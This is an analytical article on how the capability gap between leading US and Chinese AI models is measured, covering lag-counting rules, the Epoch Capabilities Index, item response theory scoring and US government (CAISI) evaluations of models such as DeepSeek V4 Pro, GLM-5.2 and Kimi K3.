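# Measuring the capability gap between leading US and Chinese AI models

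## What it means to be some months behind

The AI capability gap between the United States and China is the difference between what each country's best models can do. Analysts usually state it as a length of time. The frontier is the highest capability that any model had reached by a given date, and "US frontier" and "Chinese frontier" mean the best model from each country.

Estimates of the gap differ widely even when they concern the same model. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. US policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* recounted, but K3 seemed to match models that had defined the US frontier only weeks before. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated the lag in several ways, with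 results from 1.2 to 6.1 months. The spread came partly from the choice of test and partly from the rule for counting months. On each of the two indices scaling01 used, changing only the rule moved the estimate by about 1.7 months.

### The developers and their models

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three companies competing at the US frontier. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are behind them but also build their own models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has the top score, 65, on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). On 17 November, the firm's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google also has Gemini 4 Neon, which Kan, Megalaa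 and colleagues (2026) reviewed along with other new models on 26 November in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

More companies compete in China, where Gul counts dozens that make competitive models, including giants such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei and the food-delivery company Meituan. The companies that recur in estimates of the gap are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, is the leading Chinese model as of early December 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index on 27 October, Moonshot had not yet published the parameters of K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the models that anyone could download.

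An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, and its weights are the parameters that training produces. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). The research organisation Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the frontier US models are closed, so many writers use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between the countries. However, some Chinese models are closed and some US models are open-weight. Alibaba offered its large Qwen3-Max of September 2025 only through an API. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Ergo, the best US open-weight model, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

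### What the tests measure

Nearly every estimate of the gap starts from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. If the tasks are public, developers can train on them or on very similar material, and the score then overstates what a model can do with unfamiliar work. A held-out, or private, test keeps its tasks unpublished to prevent this. *How far behind are open models?*, a post-January 2025 analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

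The size of the gap also depends on the subject. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put China six to twelve months behind. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) later compared that estimate with the arrival of K3. But Amodei was talking about the most dangerous cyber capabilities, while much of the excitement in July was about coding web pages. K3 topped a ranking for that work, yet on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, it scored below a US model seven months older, as scaling01 pointed out. A country can be level in one field and most of a year behind in another, and a single figure for the gap has to average over such differences in some way.

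### Three ways of computing a lag

Even once the test is settled, "behind" has two meanings. The backward-looking gap is the time since the best US model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. It measures the past, and is generally what people mean when they quote a gap without explanation. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's US frontier. It is a forecast that depends on guesses about chips, talent and the speed of future research.

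Measuring past gaps is complicated because companies release models every few weeks or months, so the frontier moves in steps, and a new Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier US one. The following example uses invented releases from two countries, all within one year and scored on the same scale.

| US release | Score | Chinese release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100 | 1 February | 90 |
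| 1 April | 106 | 1 May | 94 |
| 1 July | 112 | 1 August | 97 |
| 1 October | 118 | 1 November | 114 |

How far behind is China on 1 November, when its model with 114 points comes out?

One way to measure the lag is to find the last US model that scored below the Chinese model. That is the July model, with 112 points, so the lag is four months. This slightly overstates the lag, because the Chinese model is better than the July model.

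Another method measures the lag from the first US model to score at or above the Chinese model, here the October model with 118 points. This gives a lag of one month but errs in the other direction. It understates the lag because the Chinese model has not reached 118. Raschka uses this rule, so his figures are likely to be lower than others.

The third method fits a straight line to each country's scores and measures the gap between the lines in months. The US line rises by 2 points a month and the Chinese line by 2.5. The three weaker Chinese models of the spring and summer lower the Chinese line, so on 1 November it stands at 110 rather than 114. The US line passed 110 on 1 June, so by this method China is five months behind, a longer gap than either of the other methods gives.

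The same eight numbers yield a lag of one month, four months or five. The trend figure falls outside the range of the other two because the November model was a leap beyond what earlier Chinese releases suggested. K3 produced the same pattern on both of the indices that scaling01 used. Scaling01 still prefers trend lines because they treat the two countries alike and show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but concedes that they depend on the shape of curve chosen and hide any sudden break. The trend line overstates the lag if the leap is the start of a faster trend, but is the better guide if the leap is a fluke. Only the next few Chinese releases can show which it was.

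The first two rules differ most when the frontier does not advance for a long time. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). For a Chinese model slightly better than GPT-4 but worse than its successor, the two rules would have given lags about a year apart. Now that US companies release flagships every month or two, the choice of rule changes the lag by less, though still by weeks.

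A backward-looking gap also grows by one day for each day that China releases nothing better. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. A figure taken on the day of a Chinese release shows the gap at its smallest, while an average over many days smooths out these rises and falls.

The backward-looking gap does not measure how far the leader has advanced since passing the follower's current level. Suppose that in the invented example a US company releases a model with 130 points on 1 December. The date on which the US frontier passed 114 points does not change, so the backward-looking gap grows only by the month that has elapsed. The forward-looking gap more than doubles. On 1 November the Chinese trend line was a little over three months from reaching the US frontier of 118 points,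 but on 1 December it is seven months from reaching 130. Some forecasters, including scaling01, measure the forward-looking gap from the day the US model came out instead of the day of the forecast, which makes the gap even larger.

### Points and months

Months and points measure different things. To turn a difference in score into a lag, one divides it by the speed of the frontier:

lag in months = difference in points ÷ points that the frontier gains per month

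The frontier is advancing faster than it used to. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Epoch AI puts the rate for models without that ability at 6 points a year. A 7-point gap therefore equals 14 months of progress at the older pace and 6 months at the newer one.

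A gap can shrink in months while it grows in points if the frontier speeds up. If the laggard is 6 points behind and the frontier gains 6 points a year, the lag is twelve months. If the difference then widens to 8 points while the frontier speeds up to 14 points a year, the lag falls to about seven months. It would be accurate to say either that China was catching up or that it was falling further behind. It may matter more that a country can keep the same lead in months while its advantage in what its models can do grows. In this example, a six-month lead is 3 points at the old pace and 7 points at the new one.

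Dividing the score gap by the yearly rate of progress gives only a rough estimate of the published lag, which also depends on how catching up is defined. Between January and May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 points on the index. At 14 points a year, that would be nearly seven months, but Epoch AI reported an average of four. Index scores are estimates with a margin of error, and Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch had earlier reported a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

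Points on different scales, or on different versions of the same scale, are also not equivalent. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted on 23 October that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index so that private test sets or held-out answers made up 60% of it. It reported that Opus 5.5 still scored 58 but K3.1 Pro now scored 46, which widened the gap from 3 points to 12 although neither model had changed.

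### Which date starts the clock

A model's age depends on which event you count from. First its developer finishes training it. The developer's staff then use it, often for weeks, before the company offers it to customers. If the model is open-weight, the company may release the weights later still.

The last two dates are known for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot offered the model through its API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later. Raschka counts 64 days to the release of the weights; the lag to the API release is 52 days. The weights release is the right date for a company that wants to run the model on its own machines, but measuring what Chinese developers are able to build requires a date earlier than both.

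The same holds on the US side, where the delay can be longer. Anthropic's staff could use some version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Scaling01 could find no date for the end of its training. Public dates give a fair comparison only if developers in both countries hold their models back for about the same time. Scaling01 thinks they do not, and that more thorough safety testing at US companies could add another month to the true gap. That is a guess, since Chinese developers seldom publish their internal dates either, but it is plausible that the true gap is larger than public dates suggest. Nearly all published lags use the date a model or its weights became public, because outsiders can check no other date.

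Governments care about the gap in months because safety rules also take time, and a government that slows its own companies wants to know how much of its lead it would lose. A six-week pause looks acceptable with a six-month lead but not with a one-month lead. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) argues that K3 left US policy at a crossroads. Axios described the choice as one between tougher rules, which could hold US developers back just as China sped up, and looser rules, which raised the risk that companies would release something dangerous.

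## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its seven-month average

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers models from early 2023 onwards. The average depends on the statistics behind the index, a rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another, and scores that have since changed.

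### How the index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI notes that the best models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which it no longer distinguishes between them. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 therefore have few useful benchmarks in common. The index joins old and new benchmarks together.

It uses item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The ECI applies this to whole benchmarks, as scaling01 explains. Each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has two. Its difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. An S-shaped logistic curve connects the three:

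expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88%, and one at 170 scores 98%. The two steps in capability are equal, but the second adds only 10 percentage points because few unsolved tasks remain. If the slope were 0.05, the same models would score 50%, 62% and 73%. Epoch AI points out that a steep benchmark is good at separating models close to its difficulty but saturates quickly, while a shallow one stays useful over a wider range.

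On Anthropic's own version of the index, for example, a model rated just below 130 should score 50% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Based on the older model Claude 3 Opus's position on that scale, scaling01 expected it to score slightly under 50%, and it scored 50.4%.

Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Suppose model A has a score only on an old benchmark, model C only on a new one, and model B on both. B's two scores show how much harder the new benchmark is, which makes A and C comparable. With hundreds of models and dozens of benchmarks, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores.

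The formula doesn't determine the units. Its predicted benchmark scores would stay the same if you added 50 to every capability and difficulty, or if you doubled them all and halved the slopes. The index therefore sets the scale using two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so 20 points is the difference between them. The scale has no maximum, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

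Every other score is an estimate. Epoch AI calculates the margin of error for each one by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample from its benchmark results, in which some results appear several times and others not at all, then refits the whole index. It repeats this many times, and the spread of a model's scores gives its interval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, fits a simpler IRT model to its own tests.

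### The daily procedure

To compare the two countries, Epoch AI listed the models that had the highest ECI in their country when they came out. It dropped the first model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B, because its data start in January 2023 and these two were probably not the best models at the time.

For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model's score and calculated how long ago the leading US model last had the same score or a lower one. Scores within one point counted as the same. The average of these daily gaps is seven months.

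The frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the one-point tolerance equals 26 days of progress. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, it equals two months.

The maximum gap is the 14 months between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and that of DeepSeek-V2, the first Chinese model to match it, in May 2024. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.54 against GPT-4's 125.76, so it counts as a match only because of the tolerance. The average includes this gap, so it reflects the early period as much as the recent one.

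When Epoch AI published the average, it added that no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. By the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 on 27 January 2026, nine months after o3 came out, with 148.22 points to o3's 147.06. Many Chinese models have passed o3 since.

### How a margin of error becomes a margin in months

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, shows how much the lag depends on the exact score. In the table behind the seven-month average, Epoch AI gives it 145.05 points, with an interval from 142.80 to 146.99. The next table gives the lag for the central score and both ends of the interval. The calculation includes every US model that held the record at some point and applies the one-point tolerance.

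| Score of Kimi K2 Thinking | Last US leader it matched | First US leader more than a point ahead | Lag since the better model came out | Lag since the matched model came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142.80 (low end) | o1, 17 December 2024 (142.28) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 (144.03) | 7.4 months | 10.6 months |
| 145.05 (central) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 (144.03) | o3, 16 April 2025 (146.76) | 6.7 months | 7.4 months |
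| 146.99 (high end) | o3, 16 April 2025 (146.76) | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 (148.75) | 4.9 months | 6.7 months |

The fourth column takes Epoch's description literally, so it counts the US frontier as "the same or worse" until a better model replaced it. By that rule, the lag was between 4.9 and 7.4 months. The range is lopsided around 6.7 months because US companies release models at uneven intervals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 came out three weeks apart, so a lower score moves the date only slightly, while a higher one moves it by almost two months.

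A single minor model can matter as much. Without o3-pro, an enhanced version of o3 that is easy to overlook, the first US model clearly ahead of the high score would be GPT-5, from August, and the shortest lag would be 3.0 months instead of 4.9.

Epoch AI may not have measured the lag as the fourth column does. DeepSeek-R1 appeared on 20 January 2025, only 34 days after o1 had clearly surpassed R1's level, so by that method the lag that day would be about one month. But the reported minimum is four months. That fits the fifth column better, because o1-mini, the last US leader that R1 matched, was then just over four months old. If the average is also based on the age of the matched model, seven months is a high estimate of the lag.

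The calculation also treats the US scores as exact, although o3's interval ran from 144.48 to 148.80. But one cannot simply add the two models' margins, because both models took many of the same tests and will share some errors. For instance, if a benchmark is easier than the index assumes, both scores may be too high, but the difference between them changes little.

Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. By September 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking had risen to 146.11 in the data Epoch AI used, and o3 was at 147.06. The difference had shrunk to 0.95 points, just inside the tolerance, so the two now count as equal. Although neither model had changed, this reduces the central lag for November 2025 from 6.7 months to 4.9.

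An older case is more extreme. In the 2025 data, the May and September 2024 versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro shared one score of 132.33. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released on 19 September 2024, scored 129.26, so it appeared to be about four months behind the May version. In the newer data, the two Gemini versions have separate scores, 127.17 and 132.69, and the May version is no longer ahead of Qwen2.5-72B. The first US model clearly better than Qwen2.5-72B is now o1-mini, which reduces the lag to seven days.

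Averaging over hundreds of days reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. The ECI lag for any single release is uncertain by a month or two in either direction, so a figure such as "6.7 months" is more precise than the data allow.

### Why 8 points came out as four months

In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 points on the index. Frontier models would take nearly seven months to improve by that much, but Epoch AI reported a lag of four months. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI determines whether a model has caught up.

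For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open model with earlier closed leaders in every bootstrap sample. Both scores in a sample come from the same fit of the index, so the comparison accounts for their shared errors. If the open model was ahead of a closed leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up with that leader. The lag was the time since the latest date whose closed leader the open model had plausibly caught up with.

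An open model could thus be behind in 19 samples out of 20 and still count as level. This result is two months shorter than the six months Epoch AI got by requiring a strictly higher score. The frontier rises a little over 2 points in two months, so the 5% test in effect allowed a deficit of about that size. The remaining difference, between six months and nearly seven, is small and about what one would expect from using a frontier that moves in steps instead of a straight line.

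Six months is the better estimate of how long ago closed models were only as good as today's open ones. Four months is closer to the shortest lag that the data do not rule out. The 5% test is also easier to pass when the scores are less certain. If Epoch AI had fewer results for open models, the intervals around their scores would widen and the measured lag would tend to shrink, even though the models would be no better.

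For almost the same years, 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI put open models three months behind and Chinese models seven months behind, although most leading Chinese models are open. One reason for the difference is that the best open model was sometimes American. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 127.77, while the best Chinese model had 125.54. Another reason is probably that the tests differed. Epoch AI compares the three-month figure directly with the later four-month figure, and if the earlier figure also rests on a lenient test, that alone would account for a good part of the difference between three and seven months. The stricter version of the open-weight lag is the better stand-in for the Chinese lag.

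### Kimi K3 and the other models of 2026

Kimi K3 had no ECI score when Moonshot announced it. Scaling01 first estimated a score of 158.3 from the model's result on the Artificial Analysis index, which is highly correlated with the ECI. The first results from Epoch AI's own tests then showed that K3 was weak in advanced mathematics. A direct calculation from the available benchmarks gave 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

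That score fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). K3 was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, depending on which of the two it is compared with. Based on Scaling01's trend lines, the lag was 6.1 months.

Epoch AI now lists K3 at 157.33, up 1.8 points, with an interval from 154.74 to 159.70. The frontier usually takes a month and a half to gain that much, but the lag range is still 4.4 to 5.3 months because K3's score remains between those of the same two models. With the one-point tolerance, the lag on release day was 4.4 months. The low end of K3's interval gives a lag of 5.3 months, and the high end gives 2.8 months.

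The September data also let us apply the literal version of the US-China rule to other Chinese releases. The table lists six models that set a Chinese record.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First US leader more than a point ahead | Lag on release day | Points behind the US leader that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 months | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3-pro | 4.9 months | 4.2 |
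| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 months | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months | 5.2 |

R1, an early reasoning model released four months after OpenAI's first ones, had the shortest lag of any Chinese model. US companies then pulled away again. From November 2025 to May 2026, the time lag on release day hardly changed, but the gap in index points almost doubled, from 4.2 to 8.2, because the US frontier was advancing unusually fast.

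K3 reversed part of that, cutting the best Chinese model's lag from 8.9 points and 7.1 months the day before its release to 5.2 points and 4.4 months the day after. Two other Chinese companies soon came close to K3's score, which makes it less likely that the jump was a fluke. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.42 on 2 August and DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro scored 155.18 on 13 August, both well above the Chinese record of May. By the same rule, the average lag over all days from 1 January to 13 August 2026 is about six months. That is somewhat less than the seven months for 2023 to 2025, but given the doubt about how Epoch AI counted, the difference is too small to prove that China is catching up.

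Epoch AI's data of 1 September contain nothing newer than mid-August, so they cannot be used to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. They include a projection that the next model to take the US lead in early December would score about 169 (90% range 165 to 175) if the trend since September 2024 continued. A Chinese model five months behind that line would score about 163. The projection may be too high, because by 13 August, when the trend line had reached 164.5, no model had beaten the record of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June.

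### Missing results and the limits of one number

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive an ECI score, and a score based on so few can be close to meaningless. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, has a central score of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8 in Epoch AI's data. The interval spans more than a year of progress at the frontier, so the model could have been anywhere from far behind the US leaders of its day to far ahead of all of them.

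Wide intervals at least show that a score is uncertain. Missing results are a worse problem if they are not a random selection, because the index assumes that one capability explains all of a model's scores and so treats the model as equally strong on the tests it did not take. Companies choose which results they publish. Of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of K3, 24 tested vision or agentic work (tasks that a model carries out in many steps with tools), and scaling01 found none on cyber capabilities, biology, chemistry or long documents. K3's estimated score dropped by almost 3 points once real benchmark results, including advanced mathematics, replaced the conversion from another index. Epoch AI reduces the problem by running many tests itself, but new models always start with few results.

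Some of the best US models have no Epoch AI score. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but published the model's position only on its own version of the index. Scaling01 converted this to about 161 ECI points, with an interval from 158 to 166. The omission does not affect how far behind K3 was, because the US frontier had passed K3's level before April. However, for about two weeks the frontier was probably about 2 points higher than in Epoch AI's list of released models.

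Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low, because companies hold back some of their strongest closed models and open models tend to do worse on private tests. Both reasons also apply to the comparison between the United States and China. The error intervals account for neither, since they cover only the uncertainty from the choice of benchmark results. The true lag is therefore more likely to be above the published figure than below it.

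Even with complete data, the ECI would leave out some differences between models. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI although it is very capable in its own field. The index also doesn't reflect how much computing a model uses. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5.2 the same score at every level of reasoning effort, from low to extra high, although higher effort takes more computing. Scaling01 argues that the ECI understates the gap because Chinese models reason less efficiently than US ones.

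A single number is useful because a model that does well on one hard test usually does well on others. The ECI and the Artificial Analysis index agree closely even though they weight their tests very differently, which would not be possible if models' abilities in mathematics, coding and science were unrelated. The ECI is therefore a reasonable guide to the overall gap between the two countries' models, but it doesn't reliably show the gap in a particular dangerous ability. K3 can be 4.4 months behind overall and much further behind, or not behind at all, in finding security flaws, so a government worried about cyberattacks needs a test of that ability.

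## US government tests of Chinese models

The US government makes its own estimates of the gap. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by May, about eight months behind the US frontier. That is three months more than the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index for the best Chinese model at the time.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its present name. It is the government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign models and whether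 those models introduce security flaws or foreign influence. Its reports therefore cover censorship and resistance to misuse as well as capability.

### The evaluations of 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models, which compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones. The best DeepSeek model, V3.1, scored below the best US model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, while V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, the best US model scored 90.2% and V3.1 scored 89%. The evaluation did not express the gap in months.

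CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November and published the results on 12 December. It rated K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, a cyber test. On SWE-Bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software, K2 Thinking scored 56.2%, compared with 54.8% for V3.1. The gain was larger on CVE-Bench, another cyber test, where K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%.

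K2 Thinking's lag varied by subject. It scored below Anthropic's Opus 4, released more than five months earlier, on all three of those tests. In mathematics it was close to GPT-5, released three months earlier, and slightly ahead on one of the two tests.

### From answers to a rating

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out on 1 May 2026, did give a lag in months. It rests on the simplest form of item response theory, with one number for each model and one for each task:

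p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. Unlike Epoch AI, CAISI rates single tasks instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope, which means assuming that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts scores well.

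CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

The ratings are easiest to read as odds. The odds of success are p ÷ (1 − p), which in this formula equals e^(θ − δ). If you divide one model's odds on a task by another's, the difficulty cancels out and only the difference in capability remains. On the scale that CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes, 400 points stand for a factor of ten:

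ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving any task. Each rating has a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18. GPT-5.5 should solve 61% of the tasks that V4 has a 10% chance of solving, 93% of those where V4 has a 50% chance, and 99.9% of those where V4 has a 99% chance.

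Average scores can differ by much less than this suggests, because most benchmarks contain tasks that are easy for both models and tasks that neither can do. Suppose V4 has a 99% chance of solving each of 40 tasks in a 100-task benchmark, a 50% chance on each of another 20 and a 0.1% chance on each of the other 40. It should score about 50%. GPT-5.5, with 14 times the odds on every task, should score about 59%. The odds ratio calculated from those two averages is about 1.5.

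To convert the rating into months, CAISI matched V4 to the US model it resembled, GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, about eight months before V4. CAISI's trend lines gave the US frontier roughly the same lead. The US frontier had gained about 460 points in under nine months, or more than 50 a month, so the 28-point margin of error on V4's rating equals only about half a month.

The rule for counting months matters more and may explain most of the disagreement with the Epoch index. Kimi K2.6, the Chinese leader on that index in April 2026, scored one point above GPT-5. Its five-month lag starts from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first clearly better US model, in November 2025. CAISI counted V4's lag from GPT-5's release, and by that rule K2.6 was also just over eight months behind.

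### What V4 was bad at

V4 was tested on nine benchmarks. The table shows its scores alongside those of GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (imputed) | 39 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 7 |
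| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 34 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 5 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 3 |

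The mathematics tests are now too easy to reveal a large gap between the US models and V4, if one exists. The three tests have 30, 55 and 58 problems at the level of advanced high school competitions, and GPT-5.5's lead is about one problem on the first, zero on the second and fewer than two on the third. Scores on GPQA-Diamond are also close to the ceiling.

GPT-5.5's average lead is 20 percentage points when each domain has equal weight, and about 18 of those points come from three benchmarks: the cyber set, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench.

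PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test. A model must rewrite a command-line tool (a program operated by typing instructions) in another programming language. Its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. CAISI used its "semi-private" tasks, which are unpublished, though a few outside parties may have seen them.

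The largest lead in the table is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden string of text. This lead is also the least certain, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the challenges and used the formula above to estimate its score on the full set. The estimate is plausible, since V4 performs much like GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified too, but it wouldn't reflect any particular strength or weakness V4 has on the challenges it did not attempt.

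### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's estimate of the lag was six months longer. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score in its own run, so the difference between the estimates does not mean that DeepSeek misreported its scores.

The disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's table, V4 beats Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and is one point behind it on GPQA-Diamond. A report limited to such tests could accurately rank V4 alongside a two-month-old model. Opus 4.6 leads by 14 to 17 points on the cyber set, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek had not reported results for any of these.

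DeepSeek V4 scores 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 44% on the unpublished PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini drops by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench seems to be harder for any model of that class, American or Chinese. V4's drop is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek trained it on public benchmarks. The scores do show that a single familiar coding test can hide a large difference in ability.

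### GLM-5.2 and the tests since July

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. In cyber, for which CAISI fitted separate ratings, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the lag was four months.

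Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. On PortBench, it scored 42%, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6 and 61% for Opus 4.8. As with V4, the model fared worse on the unpublished test than in its developer's own comparison.

The tests changed between the two evaluations, so the fall in the measured gap from eight months to six may not reflect progress alone. ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had one of its worst results, is not among the 15 benchmarks that CAISI lists for GLM-5.2. A new cyber test, ExploitBench, gives models a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scores how powerful an attack they can build from it.

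The two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and V4, scored almost the same on the benchmarks they both took. GLM-5.2 leads by seven points on the capture-the-flag set, where V4's score is an estimate, and the two are within about two points on everything else. Yet CAISI matched V4 with a US model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December. Some of that four-month difference probably comes from the change in the mix of tests, and V4 might also have looked closer to the US frontier without ARC-AGI-2.

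CAISI (2026) published the assessment on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so GLM-5.2 may no longer have been the best Chinese model by then. GLM-5.2 is still the latest Chinese model with a general rating from CAISI. The later tests have covered cyber capabilities. One was a joint test of K3 by UK AISI and CAISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that K3's overall cyber rating rests on a single benchmark.

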